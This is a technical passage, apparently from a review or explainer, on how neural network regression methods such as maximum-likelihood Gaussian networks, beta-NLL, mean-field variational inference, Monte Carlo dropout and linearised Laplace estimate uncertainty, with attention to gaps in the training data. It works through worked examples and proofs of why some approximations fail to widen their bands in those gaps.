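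For neural networks, this premise is usually reasonable, because people choose a network when they don't know the shape of the function. The in-between uncertainty of the exact posterior can also be useful on real data. Foong and colleagues used the wide-network Gaussian process to choose 50 measurements from a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs, always taking the point where its variance was highest. Its test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were chosen at random.

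Assuming too little flexibility can also be the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the true functions are drawn with L = 1 but the analyst assumes L = 2 in the two-point example. The analyst reports a standard deviation of 0.19 at x = 0, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.60. A band of three reported standard deviations on either side of the prediction therefore misses the true curve about a third of the time. In the opposite case, the analyst reports 0.60 and the actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.19. The band is then about three times too wide, which may lead to an unnecessary measurement but won't hide an error.

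However, a wide band may only mean that the prior is too loose. Yao and colleagues make this point about their flattened cubic, where they take HMC's wide band in the gap as a sign that the model perhaps has "more flexibility than needed". HMC's 95 percent intervals were 3.09 units wide on average, and the noise alone accounts for 1.96.

Their prior was very loose because they gave every weight a standard normal prior without scaling it to the width of the network. If this includes the biases, the function's standard deviation before any data is about 5 at x = 0 and 21 at x = 4, where the true curve only reaches 6.4. The problem gets worse with depth. Foong and colleagues calculate that the same prior on a network with four hidden layers of 50 units gives a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. A huge band in the gap would be a correct posterior for such a network, but useless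 as a description of the data.

Izmailov and colleagues report that the performance of their Bayesian networks was fairly robust to the scale of the prior, but they measured this on image and text classification with ordinary test data. They suggest that larger weights may stop mattering once the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Regression outputs have no such bounds, and a gap has no data to constrain them, so the scale of the prior may still matter there.

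Despite the objection, the gap test is still useful for checking whether a method calculates the posterior correctly. The method can be compared with HMC or the Gaussian process limit under the same prior, and several popular approximations fail that check. Whether the prior suits the problem is a separate modelling question, and a single true curve is weak evidence about it.

Drawing the true function from the prior is one way to remove the second question. Izmailov and colleagues did this in their toy problem by generating the data from a random network with the same architecture and weight distribution. Over many such draws, exact posterior intervals contain the truth at their stated rate. They showed one draw, and the true curve stayed within the band of three standard deviations. Yao and colleagues instead used fixed curves. The second suited their prior better, but the 95 percent intervals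 from HMC still covered only 86 percent of the test points. That may be bad luck with one curve, or the prior may still not have matched it.

Better prior knowledge can also narrow the band where there is no data. Suppose someone knows that a function repeats every 3 units. Measurements between 3 and 4 then determine its values between 0 and 1, so the band should be narrow in that interval even without measurements there. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this creates a trade-off, because the assumptions that help a network generalise can also lower its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) found that even exact inference with common architectures doesn't reliably give high uncertainty on such inputs, and that finite networks sampled with HMC behave consistently with the infinite-width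 limit. A correct posterior therefore need not give high uncertainty for every input far from the training data.

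## What do direct regression and maximum-likelihood Gaussian networks show?

Direct regression and maximum-likelihood Gaussian networks both learn a single setting of the weights, so neither has a term for uncertainty about the model. The Gaussian network can estimate the noise well where there are enough data, but its training does not determine its predictions in gaps in the data.

### A curve with a constant band

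Minimising squared error is itself a form of maximum likelihood. Suppose each output y has a Gaussian distribution around the network's prediction m, with variance s². Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of one observation is

log(s²)/2 + (y − m)²/(2s²)

If s² is the same for every input, the first term is constant and the second is the squared error multiplied by a constant. Minimising the sum over the training data then gives the least-squares curve, whatever the value of s². Direct regression therefore assumes constant noise without estimating its size, and the network has no output that could be used to draw a band.

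An experimenter can add a band afterwards from the residuals, the differences between the observed outputs and the fitted curve. The value of s² that minimises the same loss is the mean squared residual. This is usually too small, because fitting has already pulled the curve towards the noisy points. *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (Bishop and Qazaz, 1996) gives the simplest case, N measurements of a single quantity. Measuring the scatter around the sample average instead of the true mean multiplies the expected variance estimate by (N − 1)/N.

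A more flexible curve leaves smaller residuals on its training data, so their mean square underestimates the noise variance by more. When the noise variance is 9, a cubic polynomial with four free coefficients fitted to 20 points leaves a mean squared residual of 7.2 on average. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 300 weights, so it can pass through all 20 points and leave residuals of zero. Residuals on held-out data avoid this problem.

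A constant-width band estimated from held-out residuals describes the typical distance between the fitted curve and a new measurement, averaged over inputs like those in the training set, but its width can be wrong at nearly every input. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) uses a one-dimensional problem where the true curve is sin(3x) sin(5x) for x between 0 and π/2, and the noise variance is 0.02 + 0.25(1 − sin 5x)². The standard deviation of the noise ranges from 0.14 to 1.01, while the best constant value is about 0.58. A band based on that constant is about four times the correct width where the noise is lowest and a little over half the correct width where it is highest.

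The constant band also keeps its width in a gap in the data. That width is computed entirely from residuals at other inputs, so it does not estimate the uncertainty in the gap.

### An output for the noise

Nix and Weigend added a second output that estimates the variance at each input. They gave it its own hidden layer and used an exponential function to keep it positive. The loss is the same as before, but s² now depends on x, so the logarithm term can no longer be dropped as a constant.

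To find the best s² at one input, we average the loss over the outputs that could occur there. With R for the expected squared residual, the average of (y − m)², the expected loss is

log(s²)/2 + R/(2s²)

Its derivative with respect to s² is 1/(2s²) − R/(2s⁴), which is zero when s² = R. If f is the height of the true curve at that input and σ² is the true noise variance, then

R = σ² + (f − m)²

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, so the best variance is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. In the cubic task, a network that predicts a mean of 25 at x = 3, where the true value is 27, should predict a variance of 9 + 4 = 13, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 instead of 3.

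Substituting s² = R into the expected loss gives log(R)/2 + 1/2, which is smallest when m = f. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is therefore lowest when the network predicts the true curve and the true noise.

With a real network, some of the reported "noise" may be misfit that a better curve would remove. When Nix and Weigend applied their network to a recording of a laser's intensity, the only noise they knew of was rounding error of at most 0.5, roughly the same everywhere, but the network's standard deviations reached 6.92. They interpreted the large values as showing where the model fitted badly. Current work usually labels the same output as data noise. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the variance absorbs the whole residual error and that the method treats all of it as aleatoric.

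When the curve fits well, the noise estimate can be very good. Nix and Weigend trained a network on 1,000 points from their one-dimensional problem and tested it on 100,000. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.462, compared with 0.441 for the true curve and noise and 0.882 for a network with a constant variance. About 67.0 percent of the test points fell within one reported standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6 percent within two, compared with 68.3 and 95.4 percent for an exact Gaussian.

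### Why the gap stays empty

The training loss has one term for each training point. A gap contains no training points, so no term includes the mean or variance that the network outputs at x = 0. Two networks that agree at all 20 training inputs of Gurevich and Stuke's cubic have the same loss, even if one predicts a standard deviation of 3 at x = 0 and the other predicts 300. Validation data from the same two intervals would not reveal this difference.

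The outputs at x = 0 change during training because they depend on the same weights as the outputs elsewhere, so their values are a by-product of the fit on either side. If training also penalises steep changes, the penalty is smallest when the outputs follow a straight line across the empty interval. A network that outputs a standard deviation of about 3 at both edges will then tend to output about 3 in between. Networks with other random starts can give other values there, and deep ensembles use this disagreement.

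Gurevich and Stuke plotted this case. Three of their six methods use a single setting of the weights: an ordinary maximum-likelihood Gaussian network, an outlier-robust variant, and their own method. They reported that these three captured only data noise, while the three Bayesian methods also captured model uncertainty. The plots for the three single-setting methods show one band instead of two because their total uncertainty equals their noise estimate.

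This result is partly true by definition. The model has no ignorance term, so its classification would be the same even if the band happened to widen in the gap.

Smoothness gives classification networks some protection against overconfidence between clusters of data, but it doesn't protect Gaussian regression networks in the same way. Jordahn and colleagues consider a network that outputs a score z and converts it to a class probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the network is smooth, z must pass through values near zero as it changes sign, and the probability there is near one half. Suppose z changes by at most 2 per unit of x. Half a unit from the boundary between the classes, z is then at most 1 away from zero, so neither class has a probability above 0.73. A Gaussian regression network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, so its mean can move smoothly from one cluster to the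 next while the reported variance stays tiny throughout.

### How learning the noise can spoil the curve

The loss can also cause problems where data are plentiful. Its gradient with respect to the mean is (m − y)/s², so each point influences the fitted curve in proportion to its residual divided by the predicted variance.

Suppose the curve misses one point by 0.4, with s² = 0.16, and another by 0.01, with s² = 0.0001. The variances look right, because each reported standard deviation equals the residual. But each point's pull on the curve is its residual divided by s², which is 2.5 for the badly fitted point and 100 for the well-fitted one. Under squared error, the pulls would be 0.4 and 0.01, so the badly fitted point would have 40 times the pull of the well-fitted one instead of one-fortieth.

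This weighting is sensible when the variance really is noise, because a precise measurement constrains the curve more than a noisy one. In Nix and Weigend's problem, it reduced the mean squared error, as a fraction of the total variance of the outputs, from 0.593 with constant variance to 0.570 with learned variance. The true curve would have scored 0.563, so the weighting removed about three quarters of the avoidable error.

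Early in training, however, the reported variance mostly reflects how badly the curve fits so far. Nix and Weigend warned about this in 1994. The network treats points as low-noise if it happens to fit them early, and gives them too much weight. It gives too little weight to points it has not yet fitted, so it may never fit them. To avoid this, they trained in three phases. They first fitted the curve to half of the data by squared error, then froze it and trained the variance output on the squared residuals in the other half. Finally, they trained everything together with the full loss on a fresh split.

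Many later users skipped the first two phases, and *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, by Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues, shows that training can then fail badly even on a problem that looks easy. The data follow y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Training with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss, large parts of the curve were still wrong after 10 million. The researchers tried several optimisers, and none brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise standard deviation.

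The network first learns roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matches the residuals. This state is stable because the errors above and below the line balance. When the network begins to fit the sine in one region, the variance there shrinks and those points have more influence on training. This weighting has the same effect as sampling the training points unevenly. In the badly fitted region, the effective chance of drawing a given point fell from the uniform rate of about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

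The resulting plot can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the true function or the noise level. A flat line through a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the network predicts about that much noise. The band contains roughly the right share of the points, but it is 28 times too wide and the fit misses the wave.

The standard cubic is a poor test for this failure. The best straight line through x³ between −4 and 4 leaves typical errors of about 9.7, only three times the noise. Seitzer and colleagues argue that learning stalls when errors in the badly fitted region are much larger than the noise in the well-fitted region, or when well-fitted points greatly outnumber badly fitted ones. A toy dataset meant to expose this failure needs a wavy curve and very little noise.

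### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, a modified loss that multiplies each point's negative log-likelihood by s^(2β), where the user chooses β between 0 and 1. This factor is treated as a constant when computing gradients, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The gradient for the mean becomes (m − y)/s^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error does while still learning a variance. At β = 0.5, the residual is divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the two points in the example have mean gradients of equal size.

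| Training loss | Pull at residual 0.4, s = 0.4 | Pull at residual 0.01, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian loss (β = 0) | 2.5 | 100 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 1, or squared error | 0.4 | 0.01 |

With β = 0.5, the networks fitted the low-noise sine without difficulty across a range of sizes and learning rates. On the sine with growing noise from Detlefsen and colleagues, the modified loss gave almost the same noise estimates as the ordinary loss within the training range.

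The results on real data were more mixed. Across 12 standard regression datasets, the error with β = 0.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on seven, compared with five for the ordinary loss and all 12 for plain squared error. The error fell from 2.25 to 1.12 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, but rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on the yacht data, with large variation between runs. A loss based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, had the best or equal-best likelihood on ten datasets, compared with five for β-NLL.

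In another of their experiments, the ignored points were the most important ones to predict. A network had to predict how an object slides when an agent pushes it. Trained with the ordinary loss, it fitted the easy cases very precisely and assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data, the cases with non-trivial physical interactions. With β = 0.5, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as with squared error.

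A better fit to the curve does not guarantee a correct noise estimate. In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) trained groups of ten networks with β = 0.5 on straight lines and simulated galaxy images with known noise. The noise estimates rose with the true noise, but they met the paper's standard for calibration in only 7 of 12 experiments. That standard requires the true value to lie within one standard deviation of the predicted values across the test set, so a model whose estimates scatter more can pass more easily.

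On the straight-line data, the estimates were slightly too high at the lowest noise level, even with 90,000 training points. The formula for R suggests that error in the fitted curve caused this. If the curve is typically off by 0.005, a true noise of 0.01 becomes an estimate of about 0.0112, which is 12 percent too high. The same error would make the estimate only about 0.1 percent too high for a true noise of 0.1.

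### Later remedies and a disagreement

β-NLL has become one of several standard remedies. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data, uses it as a baseline alongside two others. One of these, called "faithful" regression, trains the mean by squared error and prevents the variance loss from changing the hidden layers that the two outputs share. The curve is then as good as in direct regression.

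The drawback of the faithful method is that hidden layers trained only for the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, where the mean depends only on the first and the noise only on the second. Nothing in training for the mean makes the network retain the second input. In their tests on molecular properties, the faithful method usually had a worse likelihood than the ordinary Gaussian loss. For the internal energy at absolute zero, its average negative log-likelihood was −2.32, compared with −2.93 for the ordinary loss (lower is better).

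The other baseline predicts the natural parameters, m/s² and −1/(2s²), instead of m and s². The gradient of the loss with respect to the first is m − y, with no division by the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) adopts this form because training the mean and variance together is often unstable. But *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that on noiseless data this form can reduce accuracy, and that the ordinary Gaussian loss did better than squared error.

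Some tutorials use a simpler version of the 1994 procedure. The lightning-uq-box tutorial trains only the mean, using squared error, for the first five of 250 passes through the data, then switches to the Gaussian loss.

*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses the same weakness, which it calls "optimization laziness", and gives the gradient for the variance as (s² − e²)/(2s⁴), where e is the residual. If e² is 0.01, this gradient is about 0.5 at a variance of 1 but only 0.05 at a variance of 10, so a more inflated variance comes down more slowly. If the network instead uses the exponential output from 1994, it effectively predicts log(s²), and the gradient becomes (1 − e²/s²)/2, which stays near 0.5 in both cases. This corrects the variance faster but leaves the weak pull on the mean unchanged.

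It is less clear how often this matters outside toy problems. Jordahn and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with several remedies on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, and mostly did not see the problem. For the same molecular energy, the average error was 5.64 with constant variance, 5.89 with the ordinary Gaussian loss and 5.48 with β-NLL. On California house prices, the ordinary loss was slightly more accurate than constant variance (0.291 against 0.308). *Halo* (2026) found that learning the scale of the errors improves the forecast, and recommends it even when only the forecast matters.

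Jordahn and colleagues suggest that earlier studies stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the mean had converged. This may explain some of the poor results on real data, but not the failed sine fit, which was still wrong after 10 million updates. The difference more likely arises because few real datasets combine a complicated curve with noise as small as one fortieth of its height. The sine experiment demonstrates the failure but gives little evidence of how common it is.

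### Too few points

The opposite failure occurs when the curve fits the noise and the band shrinks toward zero width. If the curve passes exactly through a training point, the residual there is zero and that point's loss reduces to log(s²)/2, which falls without limit as s² approaches zero. The network can therefore reach an extremely low training loss by predicting almost no variance for a noisy measurement.

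The mistake is clear on new data. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the network predicts 0.3, the average negative log-likelihood on new points is about 50, even when the predicted mean is exactly right. Predicting the correct value of 3 would give 2.52.

Networks big enough to fit every point are especially prone to this. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that, for arbitrary smooth curves, the loss has no finite minimum without regularisation, a penalty on complexity. Penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough. An unpenalised mean curve can pass through every point, which lets the variance shrink to zero everywhere. If only the mean is penalised, the variance can still shrink to zero wherever the stiff mean curve crosses a data point.

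They then trained separate networks for the mean and the variance, with penalties of many strengths, on a sine and several real datasets. Weak penalties gave a curve that nearly passed through every point. Strong penalties on the mean gave a flat line and a large variance, which treated the signal as noise. The change between the two was often abrupt, with a fairly narrow useful range in between. With one measurement at each input, the likelihood alone cannot determine whether a bump in the data is signal or noise, so the answer depends on the penalties.

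A network with 100 hidden units can fit all 20 points of the cubic dataset, so the exact maximum-likelihood solution has an uncertainty band of zero width at the data. When a published plot shows a band of sensible width, something other than the likelihood has stopped it from shrinking to zero, such as a penalty, a limit on training time or a lower bound on the variance. The same method could produce a very different plot after longer training.

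The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise on held-out data. Nix and Weigend swapped the two halves of their data between phases because residuals on the first half could seriously underestimate the noise. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks trained with the ordinary loss often predicted variances of almost zero but still ranked the inputs correctly from less to more noisy. Multiplying all the variances by one factor, fitted on held-out data, restored the scale. Their method fits the curve first, then uses the trained network's hidden layers to fit a simple variance model to held-out data. On one molecular property, 200 held-out points were enough for it to outperform networks that had learned the mean and variance together.

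Toy datasets rarely have 200 points to hold back. Holding back half of the 20 points leaves ten to fit the curve, and even a constant noise level can be estimated from ten residuals only to within about 22 percent.

Bishop and Qazaz estimated the noise by averaging over possible curves, which avoided splitting the data. Their curve was a weighted sum of four fixed bumps and a constant rather than a full neural network, so they could calculate the average exactly for any given noise function. They generated 100 datasets of ten points each, with a noise variance that grew with x². Maximum likelihood systematically underestimated the noise, and its average test log-likelihood was −17.1 per point, even after excluding the worst cases, in which the curve passed almost exactly through a training point. Averaging over curves raised this to −1.38.

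## Which Bayesian networks become unsure in the gap, and why do others fail to?

A Bayesian network's uncertainty band can widen in the gap when its approximate posterior lets the weights vary together. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and the linearised Laplace approximation both allow this. Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout treat weights as independent. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, that assumption alone prevents the band from widening much in any gap centred on zero, where most toy tasks place the gap. With more layers, independent weights can produce the right band in principle, but training usually produces one that is too narrow.

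The software produces a band by sampling many settings of the weights from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and drawing one curve for each. The model ignorance at each input is the standard deviation of the curves there.

The number of weight draws matters little. Foong and colleagues used 100 in their 2019 experiment on a noisy sine, enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 7 percent. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, shows a reasonable band from only ten draws, which estimate it to within about 24 percent. So when a band stays flat across the gap, the cause is the distribution the weights are drawn from.

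### Three approximations

**Mean-field variational inference** gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and makes all of these distributions independent. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights and biases, so training has to find 302 numbers. It chooses them to maximise

E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the approximate posterior. The first term is the average log-likelihood of the data over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. For a single weight with a standard normal prior, it equals

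−log σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

This penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so training reduces a weight's σ only when doing so improves the fit to the data by more than it increases the penalty. Maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior.

Each training step draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, and adjusts μ and σ along the gradient of the objective. Foong and colleagues averaged over 32 draws and made 20,000 passes through the data. They also ran a version that allows correlations between weights, which needs 11,476 variances and covariances for 151 weights.

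**Monte Carlo dropout** sets the output of each hidden unit to 0 with probability p. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with a new random choice of dropped units each time. Unlike ordinary dropout, Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropping units after training, and each choice of dropped units produces one curve. Gal interpreted this as a form of variational inference in which the approximate posterior for a weight contains only zero and its learned value.

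The user usually sets the dropout rate p by hand, and it controls the width of the band. A unit that adds h to the output when it is switched on contributes a variance of p(1 − p)h², so at p = 0.05 its standard deviation is about 22 percent of h. More data does not necessarily narrow the band. Foong and colleagues cite a result of Ian Osband and others that, for a fixed rate and penalty, duplicating every data point leaves the dropout prediction unchanged. An exact posterior would become narrower, because the duplicates would be treated as new measurements.

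It is best not to apply dropout to the input when there is only one. *Uncertainty Quality* shows that, at a rate of 0.5, half of the sampled curves are zero everywhere, because dropout removes the only number that distinguishes one point from another.

**The linearised Laplace approximation** starts from an ordinary trained network. Training minimises squared error plus a weight penalty that corresponds to the prior, and it ends at the weights θ*, a peak of the posterior. The method then computes g(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights at θ*. This vector records how much the curve at x would move if each weight changed slightly. From the gradients at the N training inputs comes the covariance matrix of a Gaussian posterior:

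Σ = [ (1/σₒ²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + diag(1/σᵢ²) ]⁻¹

Here σₒ² is the noise variance and σᵢ² is the prior variance of weight i. (Foong and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign in front, evidently a slip, since it would make the variances negative.) Replacing the network by its linear approximation around θ* then gives the variance of the curve at any input without sampling:

Var f(x) = g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

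A band for new measurements adds σₒ².

If the model is linear in its weights, this calculation is exact. For a straight line, g(x) is (1, x), and the formula gives the variance from the example with two measurements, (1 + x²)/201.

For a neural network, the formula amounts to Bayesian regression on the components of g(x). In a network of tanh units, which output an S-shaped function of their input, the gradient for a hidden unit's bias is proportional to 1 − tanh²(a), where a is the unit's input. This is a bump centred where the unit's output changes sign. If some units change sign inside the gap, the regression includes bumps there whose coefficients the data barely constrain, so the network's predictions can be uncertain in the gap.

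The method's weakness is that inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has 20,501 weights, so the inversion takes about 2.5 million times as long as it does for a network with 151 weights.

### The sine with two clusters

In their sine experiment, Foong and colleagues gave all the methods the same prior and the same network, which had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. The bands extend two standard deviations each way.

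HMC and linearised Laplace gave narrow uncertainty bands at both clusters of data and clearly wider ones between them. The band from mean-field variational inference was about as wide in the gap as at the clusters. With correlated weights, the variational band widened in the gap but was slightly too wide at the data. HMC's band widened with the same network and prior, so the mean-field band stayed the same width because of the approximation.

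The Laplace result depends on linearising the network and on the choice of activation function. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian and running them through the real network gave a band so wide that it filled the plot. Linearising helps, even though it adds a second approximation, because the Gaussian matches the posterior only near θ*. Many of its draws land further away, where the real network's curve misses the data but the linear approximation's does not. With ReLU units, both the gradient and the band jump wherever a unit switches on.

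In a further experiment, Foong and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on the same data. The first had independent distributions for all its weights. The second had fixed input weights and independent distributions for its output weights. The third also had fixed input weights, but they computed the exact posterior of its output weights, including the correlations. Only the third network's uncertainty grew in the gap. The input weights therefore did not need to be random for uncertainty to grow, and treating the output weights as independent was enough to prevent it.

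### Why dropout cannot peak between two low points

For dropout with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the failure has a short proof. The output of the network is

f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)),  aᵢ(x) = uᵢx + vᵢ

where ψ is the ReLU function. Dropout leaves the input weights uᵢ and biases vᵢ fixed. Each output weight wᵢ is random because its unit may be missing, and the units drop out independently of each other.

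The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. At a given x, ψ(aᵢ(x)) is just a number, so

Var f(x) = Var b + Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))²

Each squared term, ψ(a)², is zero up to a = 0 and a² from there on. Its slope is zero and then 2a, so the slope never decreases, which makes the term convex in a. The term is also convex in x because aᵢ is a straight-line function of x. Multiplying convex functions by variances, which cannot be negative, and adding the results gives another convex function, so the variance of the whole network is convex in x.

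A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. If the variance is convex across a gap and the standard deviation is 0.1 at one edge and 0.2 at the other, the variances at the edges are 0.01 and 0.04. Halfway across, the variance is at most 0.025 and the standard deviation at most 0.16. The standard deviation cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere in the gap.

The proof does not depend on the data, the prior, the training method or the dropout rate, so Foong and colleagues point out that a better optimiser or a different penalty cannot help. It covers any network with fixed input weights and independent output weights, which explains the behaviour of the second of the three ReLU networks above.

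In a numerical check of the result, 50-unit networks were trained without Bayesian inference to reproduce a given variance curve with a peak in the middle. Networks with dropout produced a convex, almost constant variance, and networks with independent Gaussian weights also failed to reproduce the peak. Both were too confident near the centre and not confident enough further out.

The proof uses only one property of ReLU, which is that its square is convex. The square of tanh isn't convex because it levels off on both sides, but a weaker version of the argument still works. As x moves across the gap, a unit's input moves steadily from one value to another. The square of tanh grows with distance from zero, so inside the gap it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two edges. Summing over the units shows that the variance inside the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the edges.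 If the two edges have equal variance, the standard deviation inside the gap is at most √2 times its value at the edges, or about 41 percent higher.

With some activation functions, a mean-field approximation can become unsure in the gap. The 2015 plot by David Duvenaud and Ryan Adams shows this, and Foong and colleagues attribute it to the network's radial basis functions, units that respond only near one input value. The weight of a unit centered in the gap can be as uncertain as the prior allows without disturbing the fit on either side.

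Dropping the input as well makes the variance no longer convex, but it doesn't fix the method. Foong and colleagues prove that the variance at x = 0 still can't exceed the larger of the variances at any two points on opposite sides of it. They also prove a limit for networks of any depth. With probability p, the network loses its only input and gives the same output everywhere, so if the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). On the cubic task, the true curve differs by 54 between x = −3 and x = 3. At a dropout rate of 0.05, a network that predicts both values correctly must have a standard deviation of at least about 4.3 at one of those inputs, which is larger than the noise.

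### The bound for independent Gaussian weights

Mean-field variational inference also makes the input weights random, so the proof for dropout is incomplete here. Foong and colleagues prove a bound instead. It requires one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian distributions for all weights and biases. In one dimension, take a point p on the negative side of zero, a point q on the positive side, and a point r that is no further from zero than either of them. Then

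Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the standard deviation of the curve is 1 at both edges of the gap in Gurevich and Stuke's cubic, it can be at most 1.41 between them, which would be a visible but small widening. In the example with two measurements, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network had a standard deviation of 0.10 at the data and 0.29 in the gap. The bound would limit the standard deviation in the gap to 0.14.

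Zero has a special role because, when u and v are independent, the input ux + v to a hidden unit has variance σᵤ²x² + σᵥ², which is smallest at x = 0 and grows in both directions. The proof splits the variance of f by the law of total variance, this time conditioning on the input weights. The part due to the output weights is convex because it is an average of convex functions. The remaining part is a weighted sum of the variances of the individual ReLU outputs. Each of these variances grows steadily from x = 0 towards the side on which the unit tends to switch on, and is at least as large there as at the mirror-image point on the other side. At r, it is therefore no larger than at q for a unit that switches on towards the right, and no larger than at p for one that switches on towards the left. Adding up the units bounds this part of the variance at r by the sum of its values at p and q.

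The bound does not cover a gap from 3 to 5, because that gap does not include zero. This exception matters little in practice, since experimenters usually centre their inputs and toy gaps usually include zero. With more inputs, the bound applies only to lines through the origin and lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle. Foong and colleagues also tested lines between random clusters in five dimensions, where the bound does not apply, and still found that one-layer mean-field networks were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

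The result concerns the family of distributions, so it also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussian weights, such as probabilistic backpropagation. The original cubic has no gap, so it could not have revealed the problem.

### How correlated weights escape

A network can be uncertain in the gap and confident at the data only if a change in one weight comes with compensating changes in others. For example, three ReLU units could switch on at −1, 0 and 1, with output weights t, −2t and t, where t is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The curve is zero to the left of −1, where all three units are off. It rises by t between −1 and 0, falls by t between 0 and 1, and stays at zero beyond 1 because the three slopes cancel. Every draw is therefore a triangle inside the gap and exactly zero outside it.

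If we draw the three weights independently but keep their individual spreads of 1, 2 and 1, the variance at x = 1 is 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, because the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. With the original weights, the covariance between the first two contributes −8, so the variance there is zero.

| Input x | Standard deviation, weights varying together | Standard deviation, independent weights |
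|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 |

If measurements at x = 1 require a standard deviation of at most 0.1 there, the independent weights have to shrink by a factor of 28, which reduces the standard deviation in the gap to 0.035.

Random input weights lead to the same conflict. Foong and colleagues explain it with a network of two ReLU units, but one unit is enough to show the idea. Let the curve be w times ψ(x − c), a flat line at zero that bends upwards at c, and suppose it must pass through 0 at x = −1 and through 1 at x = 1. The bend can be anywhere between the two points, as long as w = 1/(1 − c). With the bend at −0.5, w is 0.67 and the height at x = 0 is 0.33. With the bend at 0.5, w is 2 and the height at x = 0 is 0. The exact posterior is unsure in the middle because it contains all of these curves. But if c moves from −0.5 to 0.5 while w stays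 at 0.67, the curve reaches only 0.33 at x = 1 and misses the measurement.

In such a conflict, variational inference underestimates the uncertainty in the weights. When the exact posterior of two weights is Gaussian with correlation ρ, the independent (mean-field) approximation that is best under the variational objective multiplies each variance by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.99, each standard deviation is 14 percent of the correct one. Foong and colleagues add that mean-field training tends to switch off some hidden units entirely. The weights of those units can then stay close to the prior without worsening the fit, and fewer of the remaining weights need near-zero variance.

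In these networks, the uncertainty band can widen in the gap only if the weights are correlated, but correlation doesn't guarantee that it will. A straight-line model's slope and intercept are correlated whenever the inputs are not centred, yet its band is still narrowest between the data.

### Does depth solve the problem?

The proofs for dropout and mean-field weights cover networks with one hidden layer. The limits disappear in principle with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous target curve and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded range, some ReLU network with two hidden layers matches both as closely as desired. This holds for independent Gaussian weights, and for dropout if no inputs are dropped.

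The construction for Gaussian weights gives the weights in the first two layers almost no variance, so the second hidden layer computes nearly fixed functions of x. One unit in that layer computes the target mean, shifted up so that it is never negative. Its output weight is close to 1, and the output bias undoes the shift. Another unit computes √h(x), the square root of the target variance. Its output weight is random with mean 0 and variance 1, so the unit adds nothing to the mean and adds h(x) to the variance.

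Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, extended the result from the mean and variance to the full distribution of the prediction at each input, under mild conditions on that distribution and on the activation function. They acknowledge that the theorem does not imply that training will find such a network. The network may need a very large number of units, and its nearly certain weights reduce the variational objective. With a standard normal prior, each weight with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowers the objective by at least 6.4. Thousands of such weights would lower it by tens of thousands, more than the log-likelihood of a small dataset could plausibly offset.

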